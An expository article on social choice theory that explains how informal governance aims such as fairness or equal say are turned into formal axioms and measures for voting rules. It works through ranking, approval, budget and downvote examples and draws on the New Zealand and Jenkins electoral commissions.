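# Turning informal governance goals into formal criteria for voting rules: methods and pitfalls

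## Voting rules, ballots and the criteria used to judge them

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' separate opinions into one decision. It began in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to count votes, and took its modern shape from the economist Kenneth Arrow in the 1950s. Organisations, courts and electoral commissions can draw on it when they have to choose or defend a voting rule. They tend to state their aims loosely, such as that the vote should be fair, the winner should have broad support, or the group should get the answer right. To check a voting rule against such an aim, someone must first restate the aim as an exact property or a number. The restated version covers only part of the original aim, and it is easy to miss what was left out.

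### Profiles, ballots and rules

A *profile* is the full list of ballots cast in one vote. A *voting rule* is a function that maps every possible profile to an outcome, such as a winner, a committee or a division of a budget. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, the rule is the mapping itself, and different counting instructions can produce the same mapping.

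On a *ranking* ballot, a voter orders the options from best to worst. On an *approval* ballot, the voter marks every option they find acceptable. On a *budget* ballot, the voter divides a fixed sum among projects, say 60 euros of every 100 for a library and 40 for a park, and the outcome is a division of the same kind. A voting rule can use only the information the ballot collects. A ranking shows the voter's order of preference, but not how strong those preferences are or which options the voter finds acceptable. An approval ballot shows which options are acceptable, but not how the voter would order them or the remaining options.

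The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with 21 voters who rank four candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under *plurality*, where only first places count, A wins with 8 votes against 7 for B and 6 for C. Under the *Borda count*, a candidate gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. *Pairwise majority* compares the candidates two at a time. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, which makes C the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The three rules elect three different candidates from the same 21 ballots, and 13 voters ranked the plurality winner last.

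With approval ballots, the winner would still depend on how many candidates each voter approved. If every voter approved only their favourite, A would win. If everyone approved their top two, B would win with 16 approvals. If the voters in the top row approved three candidates, those in the second row two, and everyone else one, C would win with 14. In all three cases, every ballot would honestly reflect the voter's ranking.

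*Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives another example of this disagreement, a profile of 100 voters in which plurality, Borda, pairwise majority and instant-runoff voting each elect a different option. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Pairwise majority can also fail to produce a winner. If one voter ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner.

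### Axioms and measures

Judging one of these rules better than another requires a *criterion*, which can be an axiom or a measure. An *axiom* is a property of voting rules that someone has stated mathematically and defended on normative grounds; a rule either satisfies it or violates it. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) quotes two descriptions. The economist William Thomson describes an axiom as "the mathematical expression of some intuition we have" about what a procedure ought to do in particular cases. Charles Plott, who surveyed the field for non-specialists in *Axiomatic Social Choice Theory* (1976), called it "a type of minimal expectation about system performance". Plott's wording is more modest, since it suggests a minimum that any acceptable rule should meet, whereas an intuition can demand any amount. An axiom in voting theory is at best obviously desirable,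 rather than obviously true as in logic, and people do reject particular axioms.

A *measure* is a number for how well an outcome or a rule meets an aim. One measure is the share of voters who rank the winner last, which is 13/21 for A in the example and zero for both B and C. For budgets, a standard measure is the *L1 distance* between two divisions, which is the absolute difference between the amounts they give each project, summed over all projects. If a voter wants 60 for the library and 40 for the park, and the outcome is 50 for each, the distance is 10 + 10 = 20.

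A rule can fail an axiom but do well on a measure of the same property. A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The Borda count fails this axiom. Manipulability can also be measured by counting the profiles on which a small share of the voters could change the result in their favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing work by Donald Saari, reports that Borda is the least manipulable by this measure of all the rules that award points by position.

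Rules are often confused with both measures of support and axioms. A candidate's Borda points are a measure of support. "Elect the candidate with the most points" is a rule. "The rule must always elect the candidate with the most points" is formally an axiom, though exactly one rule satisfies it. Endriss and Schmidtlein cite the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin for the observation that the formal line between axioms and rules is arbitrary. They differ in whether they can help persuade someone who does not already favour a particular rule. Someone who does not already favour the Borda count has no reason to accept the axiom about points, but might well accept that voters' names should not matter.

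### Seven axioms in words and symbols

Let R be a profile of rankings and n the number of voters. x ≻ᵢ y means that voter i ranks x above y, and x ≽ᵢ y means that x ≻ᵢ y or x = y. F(R) is the set of winners, which has several members when there is a tie. The last two rows of the table assume a rule that always returns a single winner, because a voter's ranking of options does not determine how they would compare one tie with another.

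| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The names of the voters do not matter | F(R∘σ) = F(R) for every reshuffling σ of the voters |
| Neutrality | The names of the options do not matter | F(σ(R)) = σ(F(R)) for every renaming σ of the options |
| Pareto efficiency | An option cannot win if everyone prefers the same alternative to it | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then y ∉ F(R) |
| Monotonicity | A winner that moves up on some ballots still wins | If x ∈ F(R), and R′ differs from R only in that some voters rank x higher, then x ∈ F(R′) |
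| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins alone | If #{i : x ≻ᵢ y} > n/2 for every y ≠ x, then F(R) = {x} |
| Participation | No one is worse off for having voted | F(R) ≽ᵢ F(R₋ᵢ), where R₋ᵢ is R without i's ballot |
| Strategyproofness | No voter gains by misreporting | F(R) ≽ᵢ F(R′) whenever R′ differs from R only in i's ballot |

An outcome is usually called Pareto efficient if no change would help one voter without harming another. With strict rankings, no voter is indifferent between two options, so a change harms nobody only if every voter prefers it. The usual definition is therefore equivalent to the condition in the table.

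*Axiom Format* (Thomson, 2023) sorts axioms by their form before turning to their content. An axiom's form affects how an auditor can detect violations. Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency look at one profile at a time, so a single set of ballots can reveal a violation. For example, the ballots of the 21 voters above show that neither plurality nor Borda is Condorcet consistent. The other five axioms compare what a rule does on different profiles, so an auditor has to work out what would have happened with ballots that nobody cast.

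Plurality with runoff, the rule for French presidential elections, is not monotone, meaning that a winning candidate can lose after some voters rank them higher. The two candidates with the most first places meet in a second round. Suppose 6 voters rank A, B, C; 5 rank C, A, B; 4 rank B, C, A; and 2 rank B, A, C. A and B lead with 6 first places each, and A wins the runoff by 11 to 6. If the last two voters instead move A to the top of their ballots, A has 8 first places, C has 5 and B has 4. A then meets C instead of B in the runoff and loses by 9 to 8.

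The same rule also fails the participation criterion. In an election with 11 voters, 4 rank the candidates A, B, C; 3 rank them B, C, A; 1 ranks them C, A, B; and 3 rank them C, B, A. A and C reach the runoff, and C wins by 7 to 4. If two of the four A, B, C voters had stayed at home, B and C would have reached the runoff, and B would have won by 5 to 4. Those two voters prefer B to C, so they got a worse result by voting.

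Monotonicity and participation both formalize the idea that more support should never hurt. Monotonicity takes "more support" to mean a higher place on existing ballots, while participation takes it to mean additional ballots, and a rule can satisfy one criterion but fail the other. Copeland's rule, which elects the option with the best record of head-to-head wins and losses, is monotone, but with four or more options it sometimes gives voters a worse result than if they had abstained. Hervé Moulin proved that this is true of every Condorcet-consistent rule. A stricter version of monotonicity, *positive responsiveness*, requires that a tied winner who moves up on a single ballot win outright. Plurality is monotone but fails this stricter test, because moving a candidate from third place to second does not change the number of first places.

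### The idea behind an axiom and the rules that satisfy it

Endriss and Schmidtlein distinguish two ways of defining what an axiom means. The first is by the idea it expresses, the principle a supporter would cite in its favour. The second is by its *extension*, the set of all voting rules that satisfy it, written I(A) for an axiom A. Two axioms with the same extension are logically equivalent, even if the reasons for wanting them differ.

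Their example compares Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency with two voters and two options, a and b. There are four preference profiles, and a rule may return a, b or a tie on each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. Pareto efficiency requires a to win when both voters prefer a, and b when both prefer b, but allows any outcome on the two split profiles. Condorcet consistency requires exactly the same, since a majority of two voters is both of them. The same 9 rules therefore satisfy each axiom, even though one expresses respect for unanimity and the other respect for majorities. With three voters, there are eight profiles and the axioms differ. Condorcet consistency fixes the outcome on all eight, so only one rule satisfies it, while Pareto efficiency fixes the outcome only on the two unanimous profiles, so 3⁶ = 729 rules satisfy it.

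Differently worded definitions of a criterion can be satisfied by exactly the same voting rules. For example, anonymity can be defined as requiring that no reshuffling of the voters changes the outcome, or only that no swap of two voters does. The two definitions are equivalent, although the second looks weaker, because any reshuffling is a series of swaps.

A whole voting rule can also have several justifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice gives three arguments for majority rule between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, among rules that accept every possible profile, only majority rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Condorcet treated votes as evidence and argued that if each voter is independently more likely than not to judge a factual question correctly, the majority is more reliable than any one voter. The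 utilitarian argument is that majority rule leaves the fewest people on the losing side.

These arguments for majority rule agree only while their assumptions hold. If some voters have far more at stake than others, the utilitarian argument instead supports a weighted majority, with weights proportional to the stakes. If voters are more likely to be wrong than right, Condorcet's argument counts against majority rule. Neither condition affects May's theorem. An organisation that records only "we use majority rule", without its reasons, lacks the information it would need to decide whether the rule still suits it.

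An axiom's extension, the set of voting rules that satisfy it, can help two people who argue over wording find out whether they disagree about any actual rule. But it is a poor guide to the axiom's appeal. An impossibility result proves that no rule satisfies all the axioms in a set, so their joint extension is empty, like that of any other contradictory set, even though the individual ideas may still deserve attention.

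### From a stated aim to a result

The path from what people want to who wins has six stages: stated aim, narrowed claim, model, criterion, rule and result. Suppose the 21 voters above are members of a club electing a chair, and the club's stated aim, set out in its constitution, is to give every member an equal say. A committee narrows this aim to the testable claim that the outcome should not depend on who cast which ballot. Its model has 21 voters, four candidates, ranking ballots and one winner. In that model, the claim becomes the criterion of anonymity. The committee adopts plurality, a rule that meets this criterion. Each step is defensible on its own, but the result is a win for A, whom 13 members ranked last.

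Meaning can be lost at every step in turning an informal goal into a formal criterion. When the committee narrowed the aim, it may have discarded what some members cared about most, such as time to speak before the vote or proportionality (the requirement that a group of voters gets influence in line with its size).

Modeling votes as rankings also leaves out how strongly voters hold their preferences. A model can even make a concern impossible to express. Endriss and Schmidtlein, for example, assume a fixed set of voters, so their model cannot express the participation criterion, which compares an election with and without a particular voter.

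Turning informal claims into formal criteria has led to long disputes. Amartya Sen tried to capture the idea that people have a private sphere with a condition called "minimal liberalism", under which at least two people each have a pair of social states whose order in society's ranking they alone decide. Sen's example concerns who, if anyone, reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, then for Lewd to read it. Lewd's right puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and Prude's right puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so Pareto efficiency requires society to rank them in that order. The three rankings form a cycle, so no consistent ranking exists. Sen concluded that individual rights and Pareto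 efficiency conflict. Several critics replied that the condition is an inadequate formalisation of rights, and they have a case. The ordinary right to choose one's own reading is a permission to act, and it is not obvious that it includes control over how society ranks two complete states of affairs. If the critics are correct, the theorem is still valid but has less bearing on liberalism than its name suggests.

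When choosing a voting rule to satisfy a criterion, the usual problem is that the criterion allows too many rules. For example, a rule that always elects A, regardless of the ballots, satisfies anonymity because it treats all voters equally, even though none of them can affect the result. Choosing among the rules that satisfy the criterion requires some further consideration, which may never appear in the official justification.

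Whether a voting rule serves its purpose also depends on the voters, because the rule acts on ballots, which need not match their opinions. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, five voters rank four candidates, and C wins the Borda count by 10 points to A's 9. If a voter whose true ranking is A, C, B, D instead reports A, B, D, C, C drops to 8 points and A wins. A club that chose Borda to elect the candidate with the most support across the voters' true rankings would then elect A instead of C.

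People also follow these steps in reverse. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) separates research that uses axioms to make decisions from research that uses them to evaluate, explain or justify decisions, and justification can begin after a winner has been chosen. The 21-voter profile is most awkward in such cases, because supporters of A can appeal to first choices, supporters of B to support across the whole ranking and supporters of C to head-to-head majorities, each with a serious argument. Unless the club wrote down what it meant by an equal say before the count, it has little basis for rejecting whichever argument the winning side prefers.

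## Recording what stakeholders want and choosing a model to state it in

The club electing a chair could have avoided its dispute by writing down, before the count, what its members meant by an equal say. Governments have occasionally done this for national elections. New Zealand's Royal Commission on the Electoral System (1986) drew up ten criteria for judging electoral systems. The British government gave four requirements to the Independent Commission on the Voting System (the Jenkins Commission), which reported in 1998. Both lists include some aims that translate readily into axioms and others that no axiom could express.

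### Collecting the aims in their original wording

Charters and other founding documents are the obvious place to start, and their exact words matter. The Jenkins Commission's terms of reference, recorded in Hansard for December 1997, obliged it to "observe" four requirements: broadly proportional results, stable government, more choice for voters, and a continuing link between MPs and particular areas of the country. In its report, the commission wrote that the government had asked it to "take into account" these requirements, which is a weaker instruction. It also called them "not entirely compatible", and explained that the task was possible only because none of them was absolute. Proportionality had to be "broad" rather than strict, and the terms specified "a link" with constituencies, not "the link". Summarising the list as "proportionality, stability, choice, local MPs" would drop the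 words that the commission relied on.

People at public forums raise aims that the official documents leave out. The Jenkins Commission received more than 1,500 letters and submissions and held hearings around the country. People at the hearings almost unanimously distrusted any system that would give party machines more power, a concern that was not in the commission's terms of reference. The commission warned that attendees were not a representative cross-section, but it took the concern seriously because both opponents and supporters of reform raised it. A useful record therefore includes who expressed each aim, on what occasion, and in what words.

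Complaints about past results belong in the record too, since they are often more specific than statements of principle. Paul Harris, then chief executive of New Zealand's Electoral Commission, traced the country's electoral reform partly to the 1978 election, when Labour won 10,000 more votes than the National Party but 11 fewer seats in the 92-seat House. In 1981 Labour again won more votes but fewer seats, while a third party, Social Credit, got 21 percent of the votes and 2 percent of the seats. These complaints identify two separate faults that a general complaint such as "the system is unfair" would not distinguish: the party with more votes can lose, and a party with many votes can get hardly any seats. In an interview, a good way to get similarly specific answers is to ask what result the person would find unacceptable.

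The list should be finished before anyone compares voting rules. According to testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), the New Zealand commission set its ten criteria before judging the systems by them. The country's electoral commission attached the same list to its own review of the system in 2012, so the list was still in use 26 years later.

### Splitting compound aims

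Many recorded aims contain several demands. New Zealand's sixth criterion, "effective voter participation", has three in the text that Harris reproduces. Voters should be able to understand the procedures readily, the power to make and unmake governments should rest with the people at an election, and all votes should have equal weight in influencing the result. The Royal Commission concluded that first-past-the-post, the plurality system New Zealand then used, rated well on voter participation. That single rating hides a difference between the demands. First-past-the-post is easy to understand, but it is hard to see how the elections of 1978 and 1981 gave voters the power to unmake a government, when the governing party won fewer votes than its main rival and stayed in office.

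"Stable government" also has at least two meanings. It can mean that one party has a majority in parliament, or that a government of any make-up lasts and can act. *Commission impossible*, a review of the Jenkins proposals in Times Higher Education, noted that the new scheme would have denied Britain a single-party majority in most elections since the 1960s, but also that coalitions are not necessarily unstable. The proposals therefore clearly fall short on the first meaning, but whether they do on the second is an open question. The Institute for Government's *Electoral reform and the constitution* cites recent British experience as evidence that first-past-the-post does not guarantee stability either.

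One way to decide whether to split an aim is to look for a voting rule that would meet one part of it and fail another. Plurality, for example, is easy to follow but can put the less popular party in power, so being easy to follow and putting the more popular party in power need separate entries. If nobody can think of such a rule, splitting the aim further is probably a waste of time.

### Sorting the aims

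The next step is to classify each entry by whether it concerns the voters and their ballots, the rule, the outcome, or something that no voting rule controls, such as who has the right to vote, who sets the agenda, how people deliberate and whether they trust the process. The table sorts nine entries from the two lists.

| Aim | From | What it concerns | What it can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes have equal weight | New Zealand | The rule | An axiom, such as anonymity |
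| Parties win seats in proportion to their votes | Both | The outcome, given the ballots | An axiom or a measure |
| Voters have more choice | Jenkins | The ballots | A decision about the ballot format |
| MPs have a link to a geographical constituency | Jenkins | The outcome | A limit on the outcomes that the model allows |
| The House reflects gender, ethnicity, class, locality and age | New Zealand | The outcome, and who stands for election | A measure, if the model includes these characteristics |
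| Voters readily understand the procedure | New Zealand | The counting instructions | A test with real voters |
| Groups respect other points of view | New Zealand | Conduct outside the vote | No axiom |
| Governments act decisively | New Zealand | Conduct after the vote | No axiom |
| People accept decisions they disagree with | New Zealand | Trust | No axiom, though surveys can track it |

In the formal sense, a voting rule is only a mapping from ballots to outcomes. Clear counting instructions and confusing ones that always produce the same result are therefore the same rule, so the model cannot represent understandability as a property of the rule.

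Whether the demand that the House should reflect the population is met depends partly on the parties. After New Zealand adopted mixed-member proportional representation, in which party votes determine each party's share of the seats, the proportion of women in parliament rose from 21.2 percent in 1993 to 29.2 percent in 1996, and that of Māori members from 7.1 to 13.3 percent. Harris notes that most of the increase came through the party lists. The new rule allowed parties to bring more women and Māori into parliament, but the parties still had to put them on their lists.

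Legitimacy, the last of the ten criteria, is hard to state as an axiom for a different reason. In 1993, 54 percent of voters chose the new system in a referendum. The first election under it, in 1996, led to nine weeks of coalition talks and then to a government that fell apart in 1998. From about the end of 1996 until the 1999 election, polls showed a marked preference for the old system. People's acceptance of the voting rule changed while the rule stayed the same, so acceptance cannot be a property of the rule alone.

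A voting rule also does not determine the agenda. The Jenkins Commission could only recommend an alternative to first-past-the-post, which the government would then put against the existing system in a referendum. Some opponents of reform complained that the commission should have been free to recommend no change. That complaint is about who decides which options people vote on, so no property of the voting rule could resolve it.

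Aims that no axiom captures should stay on the record, because leaving them out can bias the comparison. The New Zealand commission thought that first-past-the-post did well on the representation of constituents, voter participation, effective government, effective parliament and legitimacy. It found "severe weaknesses" in fairness between parties and in the representation of minorities and Māori. Most of the weaknesses, unlike most of the strengths, can be calculated from votes and seats, so an analyst who considered only the aims that fit a formula would have recorded most of the system's weaknesses and few of its strengths.

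### What an axiom can be about

For the aims that can become axioms, *Axiomatic Choice*, by Ben Abramowitz and Nicholas Mattei, offers a finer classification. It describes a decision as having three components: a profile, a rule, and the outcome the rule returns for that profile. An axiom divides all possible decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it. The paper classifies axioms by which components one has to look at to determine whether a decision obeys them.

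| Class | What one has to look at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The profile | Enough members must vote to make a quorum |
| Procedural | The rule | The rule must be strategyproof |
| Consequentialist | The outcome | The winner must belong to a particular party |
| Blackbox | The profile and the outcome | The outcome must be Pareto optimal |
| Caudal | The rule and the outcome | We must use plurality to choose the best paper, unless mine wins, in which case any rule will do |
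| Exigent | Any other combination | If fewer than half the members vote, we must use a rule that requires a two-thirds majority |

The examples are theirs except for the last. They also set aside trivial axioms, which every decision obeys or every decision violates.

"The rule must be Pareto efficient" is a procedural requirement and "the outcome must be Pareto optimal" is a blackbox one, though they sound alike. Suppose a rule that always elects A, whatever the ballots, is applied to the 21 voters who ranked four candidates. Eight of them rank A first, so no other candidate would be better for everyone, and the outcome is Pareto optimal. But the rule is not Pareto efficient, since it would elect A even if all 21 voters preferred B. In this election, the rule would therefore satisfy a member who cares about the outcome but not one who cares about the rule itself.

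The difference between the blackbox and procedural versions disappears when a committee is choosing a rule for all future votes, because a rule that returns a Pareto optimal outcome for every profile is a Pareto efficient rule. The difference matters when someone judges a single vote afterwards. The ballots and the result are enough to check the blackbox version, but checking the procedural version requires working out what the rule would have done with other ballots. Abramowitz and Mattei show that, for some of the more complicated axioms, a decision made by following the axiom can even violate it.

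Structural axioms need to be treated separately. If a club requires a quorum of 50 and only 30 members vote, every rule violates the axiom on that profile. A quorum may be a sensible condition for a valid vote, but it gives no reason to prefer one voting rule to another.

Whether an axiom excludes any rules can depend on the model. Kenneth Arrow required a rule to give a result for every possible profile, and his impossibility theorem depends on this condition. Abramowitz and Mattei define a rule as something that always gives a result, so every rule in their model meets the condition automatically. An aim that seems to be missing from a list of axioms may already be part of the definitions, so it is worth checking them before adding an axiom.

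### How a measure of distance divides a budget

A model specifies what a ballot contains, which outcomes are possible, and how voters compare those outcomes. The last part is easy to overlook. On a budget ballot, a voter gives only their ideal division of the money, so anyone judging a compromise has to assume something about how voters value other divisions.

Suppose three voters are dividing a budget between a library and a park. Two want all the money to go to the library, (1, 0), and one wants it all to go to the park, (0, 1). The organisers want the outcome to be as close as possible to what people asked for. Let x be the library's share, so the outcome is (x, 1 − x).

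If "close" means the least total L1 distance, each library voter is at a distance of (1 − x) + (1 − x) = 2(1 − x) from the outcome, and the park voter is at a distance of 2x. The total is

2 × 2(1 − x) + 2x = 4 − 2x.

This falls as x rises, so the best outcome is x = 1. The library gets everything, and the total distance is 2.

If "close" means the least total squared distance, each library voter contributes (1 − x)² + (1 − x)² = 2(1 − x)², and the park voter contributes 2x². The total is

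2 × 2(1 − x)² + 2x² = 6x² − 8x + 4.

Its slope, 12x − 8, is zero at x = 2/3. The outcome is (2/3, 1/3), with a total of 4/3, compared with 2 if the library got everything.

Both answers rest on the same ballots and the same stated aim, and they are compatible with the same assumptions about which budgets each voter prefers. With two projects, a library voter prefers a larger x and the park voter a smaller one, whether or not one squares the distances. Asking the three of them to choose between pairs of budgets would therefore never settle which measure is right. The measures differ in how they weigh one person's loss against another's. Under L1 distance, moving a euro from the park to the library always helps each of two people as much as it hurts the third, so L1 always favours the move. Squaring makes each further step away from a voter's ideal count for more than the last, and at x = 2/3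 the park voter's loss from another step exactly offsets the gain to the other two. Choosing between the measures is therefore a judgement about fairness to minorities, and an organisation could easily make it by accident while choosing a formula.

There are reasonable arguments for both measures. L1 distance has a natural meaning. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) explains that minimising it is equivalent to maximising the sum, over all voters, of the money spent in each voter's interest. Minimising total squared distance always gives the average of the ballots, so it satisfies a basic form of proportionality. This requires that when each voter wants to spend the whole budget on one project, each project gets a share of the budget equal to its share of the voters.

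The outcome with the least total L1 distance can be far from the average. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) proves that, with m projects, the L1 distance between them can be as large as 2 − 4/(m + 1). For two projects this is 2/3, the distance between (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3). For ten projects, the example behind the proof has eleven voters. Two want the whole budget spent on the same project, and the other nine each want it all spent on a different one. Minimizing total L1 distance gives the whole budget to the project with two supporters, although the other nine voters want to spend nothing on it.

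Voters can easily manipulate the average, however, which is a serious weakness. If the third voter's true ideal were (0.6, 0.4), an honest ballot would produce an average of about (0.87, 0.13). By asking for (0, 1) instead, the voter would get (0.67, 0.33), which is much closer to what they want. Minimising total L1 distance, with suitable tie-breaking, is strategyproof if voters judge budgets by L1 distance. Other rules fall between these two. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* introduces one that is strategyproof under the same assumption and would return (2/3, 1/3) here. It does best on total L1 distance among all known rules that are both strategyproof and proportional in this basic sense.

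Most research on strategyproof budget rules assumes L1 distance, as *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) notes, and some of its conclusions depend on that assumption. In *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) proved that no rule is Pareto efficient, strategyproof and proportional under L1 distance. They found that the three properties are compatible under *Leontief utility*, a model in which a voter judges the whole budget by the smallest fraction that any project receives of the voter's ideal amount for it.

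Their example in favor of Leontief utility is an international conference that has to divide its time among three countries. One participant's ideal split is 10, 40 and 50 percent. Splits of 0, 45 and 55 percent and of 10, 50 and 40 percent are both at an L1 distance of 20 from that ideal, so they are equally good under L1 distance, even though the first gives one country no time and the second only moves time between the other two. Under Leontief utility, the first is worth 0 and the second 0.8. Someone who has said that every country should be heard has a good reason to reject L1 distance, whatever theorems it makes possible.

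It would help to know how people actually judge budgets. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked members of an Israeli internet panel for their ideal budgets and then had them choose between pairs of alternatives. For a voter whose ideal is (50, 30, 20), three common models each favour a different budget:

| Budget | L1 distance | Euclidean distance | Smallest fraction of the ideal (Leontief) |
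|---|---|---|---|
| (41, 30, 29) | **18** | √162 | 0.82 |
| (43, 40, 17) | 20 | **√158** | 0.85 |
| (43, 26, 31) | 22 | √186 | **0.86** |

In ten polls that each compared two out of five models, about 58 percent of participants gave answers that did not fully fit either of the two. The researchers had picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most, so the models would probably do better on ordinary choices. Most participants did fit a weaker assumption, with 79 of 87 nearly always preferring a budget that was at least as close to their ideal on every project and closer on some. But fewer than one in ten treated all projects alike and also treated overspending and underspending alike, as L1 and Euclidean distance both require. An organisation that uses one of these distances should present it as its own choice, since there is little evidence that it describes the voters.

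### Two meanings of a downvote

A voter who leaves a candidate unmarked on an approval ballot may be indifferent or strongly opposed. Most cities that let residents vote on public spending offer no way to vote against a project, and in Warsaw the residents of a large housing estate protested against a playground that had won such a vote. Adding a downvote to the ballot lets voters distinguish opposition from indifference, but someone then has to decide what a downvote entitles a voter to.

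Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, worked out two answers. In their main example, 100 voters elect a committee of ten from 27 candidates:

| | Group 1 (10 candidates) | Group 2 (7 candidates) | Group 3 (10 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters | Neutral | Approve | Approve |
| 40 voters | Approve | Disapprove | Neutral |

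A common method is to subtract downvotes from upvotes and elect the candidates with the highest net scores. Group 3 has a net score of 60, Group 1 has 40 and Group 2 has 20, so all ten seats go to Group 3. The 40 voters have kept out everyone they oppose but elected nobody they support. Whether that is a fair share for them depends on what a downvote means.

On the *symmetric* reading, keeping out a disliked candidate counts as much as electing a liked one. A voter's satisfaction is the number of approved candidates elected plus the number of disapproved candidates left out. A group's claim is its share of the electorate multiplied by the most satisfaction its members could jointly get. This is 0.4 × (7 + 10) = 6.8 for the 40 voters and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the 60 voters. Satisfaction is a whole number, so 6.8 is rounded down and each group is entitled to 6. A committee made up entirely of Group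 3 meets both claims, since it gives the 60 voters a satisfaction of 10 and the 40 voters 7.

The *asymmetric* reading treats representation and blocking as separate rights. The axiom for representation, *extended justified positive representation*, protects groups of voters who approve the same candidates. With n voters and k seats, a group can claim ℓ seats if its members all approve at least ℓ candidates in common and, for each of these candidates, the size of the group minus the number of voters who disapprove of the candidate is at least ℓ × n/k. At least one member of the group must then approve at least ℓ of the winners. Nobody opposes Group 1 or Group 3, so the 60 voters can claim six seats and the 40 voters four. A second axiom, *Group Veto*, limits how many candidates can win from a set that a large group opposes. Here it allows at most (60 − 40) × 10/100 = 2 winners from Group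 2. The committee drawn entirely from Group 3 satisfies Group Veto but leaves the 40 voters four seats short. A committee with six members from Group 3 and four from Group 1 satisfies both axioms.

The symmetric reading has an awkward consequence in this example. The 60 voters like Groups 2 and 3 equally, so they lose nothing when Group 3 is elected, yet the 40 voters have to count its election as most of their fair share. Kraiczy and colleagues show that a group can even hurt itself by downvoting a candidate who had no chance. Suppose there is one seat, three voters approve b and disapprove a, two voters approve c, and nobody approves a. Under their version of Phragmén's rule, all voters earn imaginary money at the same rate, and a group can spend one unit either to elect a candidate or to block one. The three voters are the first to have a unit between them. If the rule breaks the tie between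 their two options by blocking a, they spend their money on that, and the other two voters can afford c before the three can afford b. The seat then goes to c, although a majority approves b.

The asymmetric reading has a different problem. Voters give up nothing by blocking a candidate, so exaggeration is tempting. *Proportionality in Thumbs Up and Down Voting*, an earlier version of the work, notes that this reading gives people a reason to downvote candidates about whom they are neutral, so organisers would have to limit the number of downvotes.

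Kraiczy and colleagues recommend the symmetric reading for aggregating opinions, as in choosing which statements or comments to display, and the asymmetric one when the winners are supposed to represent people. That seems right, so the choice of reading should follow from the recorded aims. This choice also affects which rules are available. Proportional Approval Voting chooses the committee with the highest total score, where a voter's first approved winner counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. It extends well to the symmetric reading. On the asymmetric reading, no rule of this type can take any account of downvotes and still guarantee groups their representation.

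### Names that promise more than the axiom

Once the model is in place, matching recorded aims to axioms by name is unreliable. New Zealand wanted "effective voter participation", and social choice theory has an axiom called *participation*, but the axiom requires only that no one gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. The rule that always elects A satisfies it, since no ballot changes the result, but gives nobody a reason to vote. The axiom does not address turnout, understandable procedures or equal weight.

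In everyday language, a *consistent* procedure treats similar cases alike. The consistency axiom instead requires that if two separate groups use the same voting rule and some candidates win in both, exactly those candidates win when the groups vote together. *Condorcet consistency* requires electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and the two axioms can conflict. Suppose one district has six voters, of whom two rank the candidates A > B > C, two B > C > A, and two C > A > B. By symmetry, any rule that treats voters and candidates equally declares a three-way tie. In a second district, two voters rank A > C > B and one ranks C > A > B, so A is the Condorcet winner. A is the only candidate who wins in both districts, so consistency requires A to win the combined vote. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so Condorcet consistency requires C to win. A charter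 that asked only for a "consistent" rule could therefore lead to opposite choices, depending on which axiom its drafter knew.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* causes the most confusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the condition applies to rules that rank all the options. If each voter's ranking of x against y is the same in two profiles over the same options, the rule must rank x against y the same way in both. Many people instead take the name to mean that a losing candidate's withdrawal should not affect who wins, and *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) explains it this way.

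The two ideas are logically distinct. A rule could ignore the ballots and rank the candidates alphabetically when there are four and in reverse alphabetical order when there are three. It would satisfy the formal condition because its ranking never changes for a fixed set of candidates. But if A, B, C and D stand, A wins, and if D then withdraws, C wins. This absurd rule shows that the formal condition alone does not stop a losing candidate from affecting who wins.

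More realistic rules show the same gap. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit examined a weaker version of independence of irrelevant alternatives that others had recommended as a protection against *spoilers*, losing candidates whose presence changes the winner. They found that it isn't sufficient, because the Borda count satisfies it but is vulnerable to spoilers, and that it isn't necessary, because their own method, Split Cycle, resists spoilers while violating it. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies the original condition. An adviser who used that condition to state an organisation's request for protection against spoilers would therefore have to reject every ranked method in use, including some that would give the organisation much of what it wanted.

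The word "irrelevant" is also contentious. A supporter of the Borda count would say that a voter who ranks three candidates between x and y probably reveals something about how strongly they prefer x to y. That may be wrong, but the axiom's name is no reason to think so.

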